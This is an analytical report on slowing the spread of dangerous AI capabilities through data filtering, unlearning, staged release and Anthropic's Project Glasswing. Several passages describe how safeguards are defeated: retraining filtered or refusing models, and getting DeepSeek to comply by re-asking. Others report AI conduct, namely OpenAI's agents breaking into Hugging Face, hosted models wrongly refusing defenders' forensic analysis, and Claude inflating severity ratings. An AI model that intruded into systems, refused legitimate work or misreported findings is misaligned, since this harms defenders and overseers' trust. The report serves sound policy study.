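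*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. The developer can serve any combination of modules from one training run, whereas filtering the training data requires a new run for each combination. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting the modules worked about as well as filtering, and both methods removed more of the unwanted knowledge as the models grew. A small amount of retraining also restored less of that knowledge in larger models.

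### Forgetting after training

Unlike these methods, unlearning doesn't require a new pretraining run, so a developer can apply it to an existing model. In RMU, a common version, extra training pushes the model's internal responses to the unwanted subject towards a random pattern while keeping its internal responses to other text steady.

Unlearning can appear to work as well as filtering until someone trains the model further. O'Brien and colleagues found that models treated with circuit breaking, a related technique, scored slightly lower than filtered models on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. But the effect of circuit breaking faded quickly even under further training on unrelated text, while the same training did not increase the filtered models' dangerous knowledge. Circuit breaking seems to block the model's use of the knowledge without erasing it.

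In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) moved the forgetting into pretraining. They first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20 percent of the text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one reversed step to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. To match an unfiltered model, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed about 20 times as much retraining as one trained with filtering alone. For a model a ninth of the size, the factor was only 3. General ability barely declined, though biology declined more. The advantage shrank with longer retraining, and on medical questions the model ended up level with one trained with token filtering.

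Teaching the model falsehoods seems less promising. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the biology documents with errors, then added the altered versions to the last phase of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because even false biology familiarised them with the vocabulary.

### How long the ignorance lasts

Filtering lasts longer than unlearning, but the ratio varies widely between experiments. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering lasts more than ten times as long, and Shilov and colleagues report about seven times. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, filtering documents lasted only 1.5 times as long as unlearning, while blanking out tokens lasted 13 times as long. The experiments differ in subject, model size and unlearning method, so none of these ratios can be assumed to hold for a frontier model.

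The reported costs of undoing data filtering are all small in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict how mutations will affect proteins, and developers usually release them with open weights. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. Filtering hurt the larger models more. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models gained only 36 percent of the usual improvement in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent for other proteins. Retraining the largest model to full performance still took only about $80 of computing. They estimate that undoing the filter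 in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to retrain a model a little can retrain it a lot for not much more money. They expect the main obstacle to be finding suitable data. The questions and documents in the WMDP benchmark cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly hazardous material would be harder to get. If they're right, how long filtering delays the capability depends on who is retraining the model. A state laboratory with its own virologists would lose little time, while an amateur would have to wait until someone else had done the work. If the model is open-weight, whoever did the work could then share the result with everyone. Customers who reach a model only through a company's servers can't alter its parameters unless the company lets them, so filtering could delay them much longer.

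### From compute to time

Even if nobody puts the knowledge back, a filtered model may acquire the capability later, once developers train with enough compute. The compute multiplier k measures how much more they need. If k is 10, reaching a given level of skill takes ten times as much compute with the filter as without it.

Suppose that developers' effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. After t years they have g to the power t times as much as at the start. They catch up when this equals k, so

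delay = ln k / ln g

Effective compute counts both the computing itself and the improvements in method that get more out of it. If computing alone grows fivefold a year, a multiplier of 10 gives a delay of about 1.4 years. If better methods add a factor of 3, g becomes 15 and the delay shrinks to about 10 months. Other multipliers give:

| Multiplier k | Delay if g = 5 | Delay if g = 15 |
|---|---|---|
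| 2 | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 1.4 years | 10 months |
| 30 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 7,000 | 5.5 years | 3.3 years |

The growth rates are illustrative, but the last two multipliers are Rathi and Radford's results for medicine in their largest models, 30 for filtering documents and 7,000 for blanking out tokens. The delay grows with the logarithm of k, so raising k from 30 to 7,000 adds only two to three and a half years.

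The 7,000 means that the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. The experiments span about two orders of magnitude in compute, so that unfiltered model appears to be smaller than any that was trained, and even the mid-sized unfiltered models were too weak for medical exams to be informative. The filter therefore postponed a level of medical skill too low to be useful to anyone. Nobody has measured k at the level where a model's help becomes dangerous, so the result does not show that filtering tokens can hold back bioweapons for several years.

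The multiplier might be larger there, since it grew with model size throughout Rathi and Radford's experiments. But they warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

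Missing labels can nearly eliminate the delay. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training text, the filtered models still learned as much about the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model learns in 85 percent of its training. That corresponds to a k of about 1.2, or a delay of three to five weeks at the growth rates in the table. Deleting modules did better, with a k of about 1.7 and a delay of two to four months. These multipliers come from training models of a single size, so they aren't strictly comparable with Rathi and Radford's, but they show how much k depends on label quality.

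The formula also assumes that every relevant developer filters. If one of them doesn't, the public has to wait only for that developer's model, however large k is for the others. Rathi and Radford say most leading companies do some basic filtering, and OpenAI says it removed hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training text of its open-weight model. But O'Brien and colleagues found no company that had published precise details of what it removed or how well this worked. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, calls the companies "incredibly secretive" and says outsiders can't tell whether they filter. A company may also filter for other purposes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves more tailored detection of individual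 harms to the future.

### Why virology is easier to remove than hacking

A filter can only remove what a model would have learned from the filtered text. It therefore works best on separable knowledge, which appears in a small, recognisable part of the training text and can't easily be worked out from the rest. Technical details of virology are a good example, because a model won't discover how a particular virus became airborne by reading novels and software manuals.

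O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering worked for them when it had worked less well for others. Earlier teams had filtered out toxic language, but a model can be abusive without knowing precise facts, and some of the filtered models were easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

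Finding flaws in code is close to the opposite case. To find a flaw, a model has to follow what a program does with its input and notice a situation the programmer overlooked, which is also how it helps programmers fix their own mistakes. It learns to do this from ordinary code, bug reports and textbooks, so a developer who wanted to filter out the ability would have to filter out much of the training data on programming too. Mythos Preview's hacking skill grew out of general training, as one would expect if the ability is entangled with programming. For such an ability, k would be close to 1, so ln k would be close to zero and the delay negligible.

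Roland and colleagues removed a cybersecurity module from their model, but they didn't test whether the model could still find a flaw in a program. The module had learned from about 40 million tokens of security research papers, and deleting it made the model worse at predicting such papers. The core of the model was trained on a large collection of ordinary code, and a larger model trained the same way might well learn to find flaws from that code. The researchers acknowledge that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with useful ones, there may be no way to separate them.

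Some cybersecurity knowledge is separable, such as the details of a particular industrial control system or a known attack tool. Filtering it out of the training data might slow down an attacker who needs it, but would do little against a model that finds new flaws by itself.

Even in biology, dangerous knowledge can't be cleanly separated from the rest. Maiwald and colleagues left every viral protein out of the training data, but for the family that includes influenza, the largest model predicted the effects of mutations almost as well as its unfiltered counterpart. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the unfiltered models had been best and so had more to lose. For other families, the models may have learned much of what they knew from non-viral proteins. Building a weapon also takes planning, troubleshooting and general laboratory technique, which a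 developer is unlikely to want to remove from a scientific assistant.

### When the knowledge comes back in a document

A model trained on data with dangerous material filtered out can still use that material if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the abstract in the prompt. Filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did poorly even with the abstract, because the technique interferes with how a model processes the subject, whether the information comes from training or from the prompt. Combining the two methods protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but none of the defenses tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

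How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the documents it finds. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a model can find the information with a search tool, so can the person using it. That is a good argument for simple facts, but a weaker one when a capable model can read fifty papers, notice that two of them disagree, and work out which method suits the user's equipment. Those tasks mostly require general skill, which filtering the training data leaves intact.

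A company that runs the model on its own servers can partly offset this weakness. Rathi and Radford expect that a model without the background knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous request, which would give the company's automatic monitors more to examine and make disguised requests easier to catch. The company can also control the documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest opening a database of sensitive material only to trusted users, which would turn the weakness into a way of controlling access. Neither safeguard helps with an open-weight model running on someone else's computer.

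### The cost to legitimate users

A filter also takes knowledge away from doctors, students and vaccine developers, partly because it removes harmless documents by mistake. According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* had to flag so many documents to catch 98 percent of the hazardous ones that more than half of those it flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little and regard better classifiers as an engineering problem that others can solve.

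Even a perfect classifier would have to remove dual-use passages, which can undermine the purpose of the delay. If vaccine researchers lose a useful assistant, they may finish later, and the filter will then have delayed the defence as well as the dangerous capability.

Rathi and Radford propose two versions of a model, a filtered one for the public and a complete one for trusted users. The developer could make the complete version by training the filtered one on the missing text. Most of the benefit comes early in that training, so the cost would be reasonable. However, Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that knowledge added late may be less useful to a model than knowledge it had from the start. Removable modules avoid that problem because the complete model learns everything during pretraining, and the company deletes modules only from the public version. But the company would have to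 build its whole training process around the modules, and Roland and colleagues admit that frontier developers may not want the extra complexity.

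## How much time does holding back a release buy?

A developer that leaves a dangerous capability in its model can still choose who gets the model and when. In 2019, OpenAI worried that people would misuse its language model GPT-2, so it published smaller versions first. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) counts 264 days from the announcement to the release of the largest version. The delay showed that a company could stage a release, but it didn't show how much protection a delay provides, because GPT-2 was far too weak to help with a serious cyber attack or a weapon.

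Some later releases have been much quicker. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 on the day it announced the model, as did the Chinese company DeepSeek with DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI itself with gpt-oss. Moonshot, another Chinese company, took 11 days with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Commey picked these examples to show the range of choices, so they aren't evidence of what is typical.

### From hosted access to open weights

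In a cautious release, people can use the model only through the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards, or withdraw the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

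Commey compares four ways of releasing a model:

- Under controlled access, approved people use the model on the company's servers for as long as the company allows.
- A defender-first window gives selected defenders the model for a limited time before its public release. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave some companies a similar head start with Mythos Preview.
- With safeguarded open weights, the company publishes the parameters immediately but trains the model to refuse harmful requests.
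- With minimally restricted open weights, the company leaves out most of those refusals.

Safeguards on a downloaded model are weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply by asking again a few times. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

Some downloadable models need hardware that few amateurs have. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, though the smaller version of gpt-oss needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. But hardware doesn't hold amateurs back for long. According to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, models that fit on consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year.

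### The adaptation buffer

The cost of matching a given capability falls quickly, so none of these policies is likely to keep it scarce for good. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A frontier target covers the best models at any given time, which keep getting more expensive, so only a few companies can build them. A fixed-capability target covers a set level of skill, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. The first developer to reach that level may need a world-class computing cluster, but a couple of years later a high-end gaming chip is often enough.

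Preventing misuse means controlling access to a fixed level of capability. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She expects that any attempt to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose, would likewise become more invasive and less effective every year.

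Toner still sees value in a delay. New capabilities appear in frontier models before they become widely available, and she calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" because people already know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could use that time to help power and water companies rework their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment, and much of this work doesn't require AI.

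The buffer is longer if developers make the capability widely available later, or if forecasters recognise earlier that it is coming. Better forecasting has the advantage of not keeping the model from anyone. When Toner wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this.

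Toner doesn't claim that the buffer will be long enough, because a new elicitation technique, or several dangerous capabilities arriving close together, could leave defenders with too little time. She also limits her argument to misuse. She is much less confident that society can adapt to the danger of losing control of AI.

### Measuring the buffer

Researchers usually estimate the buffer by measuring how long open-weight models take to match closed models' scores. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one measure of general capability, while AISI and Barry look only at cyber skills. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) uses a different general index. For each open-weight model, he measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score to the day the open model's weights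 came out.

| Source | Period or model | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average reported in October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Average from January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, July 2026 | General | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General | 175 days |
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
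| AISI | Models tested by July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The best open-weight models have mostly been two to four months behind in general skills and somewhat further behind in cyber. For example, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the 32-step network attack, about as many as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out nearly six months before Kimi K3's weights. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In another test, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The most capable ones ran arbitrary code on the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

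These differences depend heavily on the test. Raschka puts Llama 3.1's largest version only 71 days behind the frontier at its release. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, the same model matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release. In cyber, the evaluation company Vals found a much smaller gap than UK AISI and CAISI did. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a DeepSeek model achieved 73 percent of the objectives in two simulated break-ins, against 81 percent for a restricted OpenAI model. Most of the difference came from the harder scenario, in which the models had to get from one company's network into another's. DeepSeek's model reached 21 of the 31 objectives in that scenario, and OpenAI's reached 27.

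*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, offers an explanation that fits both results. It suggests that open-weight models lag less in cybersecurity knowledge than in keeping a long operation going through setbacks. Small shortfalls at each step compound, so the gap looks wider in long tests than in short ones.

Even an accurate average lag may not hold for the next capability. AISI's latest estimate compares open-weight models with closed models from before April 2026. That month, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match them.

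### Why an attacker's wait may be shorter or longer

A benchmark lag doesn't measure how long a particular attacker has to wait for a substitute, partly because it starts at a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Suppose a company finishes a model in January, and a rival will publish an open-weight equivalent in October whatever the company does. If the company offers the model on its servers from January, researchers will measure a lag of nine months between the two releases. If it keeps the model in-house until July, they will measure three months, even though attackers get the capability in October either way. Compared with publishing the weights in January, keeping them private delays attackers by nine months, provided that the safeguards on the servers hold. Keeping the whole model in-house until July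 adds no further delay, and it prevents outside defenders from using the model for those six months.

Rivals may not be so independent, however, because they can use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and suggests that this may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is so far behind in cyber capabilities. If the better model refuses most hacking requests, a rival has few answers to copy. The explanation is plausible, but the allegation is unproven. If the explanation is right, a company that delays its hosted release also delays its rivals' substitutes.

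An attacker also may not need a frontier model. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes were public but before users had received them. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Barry had estimated that the same model was six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, but anyone can already use it to attack Firefox users this way.

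How much time a restriction buys depends on the attacker. Well-funded attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight release. They may steal a closed model's weights or buy access to it through a middleman. Other attackers will wait longer than the benchmarks suggest, because they lack the chips to run a large model or the skill to turn its output into a successful attack.

### Who waits longest?

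Commey's model has three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organised criminals, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get, and defenders spread across many organisations. While the developer restricts access, each sophisticated adversary and each defender finds an adequate substitute after a random wait. If the rate of finding one is a constant s per year, the average wait is 1/s years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is exp(−s × t). When an actor has several independent routes to a substitute, such as theft and foreign releases, the rates add up.

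Commey starts by assuming that sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at a rate of 0.70. Adversaries then wait about 12.6 months on average and defenders about 17. After one year of restriction, an adversary has a 61 percent chance of having found a substitute, compared with 50 percent for a defender. In this model, restriction delays defenders more than adversaries whenever the adversaries' rate is higher.

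Defenders can also download foreign models, but they may still be slower than attackers to use them. A small hospital, for example, may not have the staff or the chips to run one, and it can't steal weights or buy access illegally. Restrictions can also hinder defenders who have access. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events with leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards wrongly flagged the evidence as an attack and blocked the work. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Commey avoids drawing strong conclusions from this incident because nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how long they delay defenders.

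An open release can also help adversaries more than defenders. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders at 1.5, most defenders will find one within a year anyway, but most adversaries won't. The release then adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' expected capability after a year as to the defenders'. Even when adversaries find substitutes faster, a release can help them more if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

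### Do defenders finish in time?

For a defender-first window to work, defenders have to finish installing protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Let m be the rate at which defenders finish deploying protection, s the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and t the length of the window in years. The chance that defenders finish first is

P = m/(m + s) × (1 − exp(−(m + s) × t))

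The first part is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second part is the chance that one side or the other finishes before the window closes. Some results are:

| Deployment and substitution | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commey's starting values (m = 2.5, s = 0.95) | 42% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| Deployment twice as fast (m = 5, s = 0.95) | 65% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
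| Faster substitutes (m = 2.5, s = 4) | 31% | 37% | 38% | 38% |
| Slow deployment, faster substitutes (m = 0.5, s = 4) | 8% | 10% | 11% | 11% |

In the last row, defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. If a company announces a one-year head start, defenders still have only an 11 percent chance of finishing first. Extending the window would barely help, because adversaries usually find a substitute long before it closes. In the first two rows, with a three-month window, doubling the speed of deployment helps defenders as much as extending the window to about eight months.

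Deployment may well be slow in practice. The Next Web quotes Papadatos of SaferAI, who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot adapt that quickly.

The formula describes one representative deployment, so 42 percent isn't the chance that a whole country is safe after three months. It leaves out fixes that don't work, the risk that one of the chosen defenders leaks the model, and events that give everybody access at once, such as an open-weight release. Suppose defenders need about five months on average (m = 2.5) and the average wait for a substitute is six months. If each adversary's wait is random, as Commey assumes, defenders finish first 56 percent of the time when there is no scheduled release. If an open-weight substitute always arrives after exactly six months, they finish first 71 percent of the time, because no adversary gets one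 early. After that, though, every attacker who can run the model has it.

### When restriction still comes out ahead

A release affects more than how long sophisticated adversaries are delayed, so Commey scores each policy by its benefits minus its harms over time, with a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. At the starting values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best. Safeguarded open weights come a close second, followed by controlled access and then minimally restricted weights. Commey only considered windows of up to two years and warns against treating 1.72 as a recommendation.

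Across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6 percent, a defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent, and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 percent. These percentages depend on which values Commey chose to try, and they aren't probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access came out best in 7.7 percent of combinations with a narrower range of inputs and 32.3 percent with a wider one.

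In the model, opportunistic misuse is one of the strongest reasons to restrict access. An amateur who would never steal an AI's weights has almost no chance of finding a substitute while access is restricted, so an open release gives him nearly the whole capability at once. Controlled access won in 2.5 percent of the combinations in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2 percent in the quarter with the most.

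The merits of releasing open weights with safeguards depend on whether the safeguards stop amateurs. Commey assumes that an expert can remove them, but that they still prevent 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13 percent less effective. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted by CBS News, considers such safeguards "effectively meaningless". The 62 percent figure looks optimistic, since one expert can remove the refusals and share the modified model with every amateur. If the true figure is much lower, the case for keeping the weights private is stronger.

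Another reason to restrict access is that a company can publish its weights later but can't recall them once they are out. If keeping that option matters enough, controlled access is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes. Restriction also has drawbacks, such as the risk that a provider fails or that attackers break into it. If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, withholding the model doesn't delay that state, though it may still hold back amateurs.

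Commey chose all the inputs to illustrate how the arguments fit together. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute, or how long defenders take to get from access to working protection. Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer either controlled access or open release. Controlled access brings in subscription revenue whether or not the delay makes anyone safer, and open release can win users for a company while other people suffer the harm from misuse. Commey would therefore tie a defender-first window to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of open-source projects covered, so that outsiders can check whether defenders are using the time.

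## What have defenders done with a head start?

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders a model that the company wasn't willing to release to the public. The project is the closest thing so far to a real test of giving defenders a head start. Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws it has reported and the patches that followed, so outsiders can partly check whether defenders used the time.

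### What Mythos Preview found

Glasswing began on April 7. Anthropic's web page for the programme, *Project Glasswing*, lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

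Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. All these figures come from Anthropic and its partners. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that when a partner quietly patches its own products, nothing appears in Anthropic's public record. Outsiders can therefore measure only the open-source part of the project.

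Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms that Anthropic had engaged, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 (about 91 percent) were real, but only 1,094 deserved the high or critical rating. At that rate, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

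Few of these had led to a patch. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the maintainers of the affected projects, and that they had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. The 530 includes 175 flaws that Anthropic passed on unchecked at the maintainers' request, so only Claude had rated their severity.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Its policy gives maintainers 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers patch without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed some fixes. Maintainers were also already overloaded. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down to give them more time to design patches.

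Anthropic also reported that high- and critical-severity flaws take two weeks to patch on average, which is hard to reconcile with only 75 of 530 having been patched. If it had sent its reports evenly between April 7 and May 22, and each unpatched flaw had the same chance of being fixed on any day, with an average wait of two weeks, maintainers would have patched about 70 percent by May 22 instead of the actual 14 percent. Unless most of the reports went out in the last few days, the two-week average probably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed and leaves out those that are taking longer.

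### When the finder owns the code

Companies patched their own code faster than maintainers patched open-source code. Anthropic sells a tool called Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to change their own code, while an open-source fix usually depends on a volunteer who first has to receive and assess a confidential report. TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) reports that some critical projects have only a handful of unpaid maintainers, or none.

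The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic didn't report how severe the 2,100 flaws were or how many flaws customers had found but not fixed. Still, anyone could buy access to Opus 4.7, so this patching didn't depend on a restricted model. Anthropic believes that Glasswing prompted many outside organisations to check their own code with publicly available models. If so, some of the project's benefit came from the public warning rather than the 50 partners' head start.

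### The count in November

By autumn, the 90-day period no longer explained the shortage of patches. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, preserves some of the May totals for flaws of every severity, and Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for November 2:

| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
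| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, Anthropic's reports grew by about 150 a week and patches by about 23. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by May 22, about 60 percent of those early reports would still have had no patch after more than five months. Some of those reports never needed a patch because they were false alarms or duplicates. The totals also aren't perfectly comparable, because Anthropic stopped counting many duplicate reports in November, which brought the number of reports below October's (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

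The checking has also fallen behind. By November, outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws. They confirmed 94 percent of those, but that rate may not hold for the other 31,590. Anthropic says human review limits the whole process. It has more confirmed flaws than it has had the capacity to report, and maintainers can't use a head start to fix flaws they haven't been told about.

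VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an outside assessment published a week later, is much harsher. It counts only 217 fixed flaws, with just 15 new fixes since September 8, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in the same period. VulnCheck sells data on software vulnerabilities, so it has its own commercial interest. Cornelißen traced the disagreement to two ways of counting. The 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger number is probably closer to the truth, but outsiders can't check all of it yet because Anthropic keeps the details of many flaws secret until their disclosure periods end. On either count, maintainers have patched only a small share of what they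 were sent.

VulnCheck also tracked 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of known flaws, and found that attackers had exploited only two. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them. The count isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, and it excludes flaws that attackers find and keep to themselves.

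### The burden on maintainers

Anthropic responded to the shortage of reviewers by letting maintainers do more of the reviewing. On October 8 it launched the OSS Scanner, which maintainers can use to request a scan and sort the results themselves. By then it had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

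Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. He received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 of them by early November. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine were still undecided. In May, he had spent hours on five supposedly confirmed flaws and concluded that only one was a vulnerability, also of low severity. Since October 26, curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be filed publicly, because so many reports were arriving from all sources.

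Inflated severity ratings make it harder for maintainers to decide what to read first. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

Cornelißen's site runs a much smaller AI search for flaws, and it checks every finding and attaches reproducible proof before contacting a maintainer. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects and, by its own count, 80 percent have been fixed. Although 120 reports are easier to handle than 5,000, the result suggests that a defender-first window would produce more patches if the developer spent more of it on checking and less on searching.

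Some companies have offered to do the fixing as well. TechTarget reports that Red Hat and IBM announced Project Lightwell in May, a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and deliver tested patches. The security company Chainguard promised $50 million and 100 engineers, and wants to become the maintainer of last resort for neglected projects. If these companies follow through, they would help with fixing, which is where Glasswing is stuck.

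### Nine weeks on the calendar

A patch protects only the people who install it. In April, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, warned that existing patch cycles "were not built for this environment" (IT Brew, *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare*, 2026). According to a 2026 Verizon report cited in GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026), organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that attackers were already known to exploit, which ought to get the most attention. The median time to fully patch one was 43 days, up from 32. Hellekson's estimate for critical flaws at Fortune 500 companies is over 40 days.

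On June 9, 63 days after Glasswing began, Anthropic announced Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview but with safeguards. Two weeks to write a patch and 43 days to install it add up to 57 days. If Anthropic reported a flaw on April 7, the typical user might just have been protected before Fable 5 arrived, but not if it reported the flaw a week later. This estimate is rough because it adds an average to a median, and it's probably too optimistic, since two weeks seems too short for most open-source flaws. Maintainers get 90 days before disclosure, which would have lasted until July 6 even for a flaw reported on April 7.

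The second group of partners had at most about a week before Fable 5. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, but they had to meet security requirements before they could start. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on, so a fix by one partner protects far more than one company. It estimated that for most of these organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Even so, Anthropic had admitted only about 200 organisations, and it expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Commey argues that a selected group can substitute for broad access only if it resembles defenders as a whole in what it covers and how fast it deploys.

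Whether the window closed on June 9 depends on Fable 5's safeguards. On June 2, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for a general release. If Fable 5's safeguards hold, attackers gain little from the model, and defenders keep their head start until an unrestricted substitute appears. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so between December 2026 and June 2027. Nearly 4,500 reports were unpatched in November, and at 23 patches a week, maintainers would fix about 700 more flaws by the end of June 2027.

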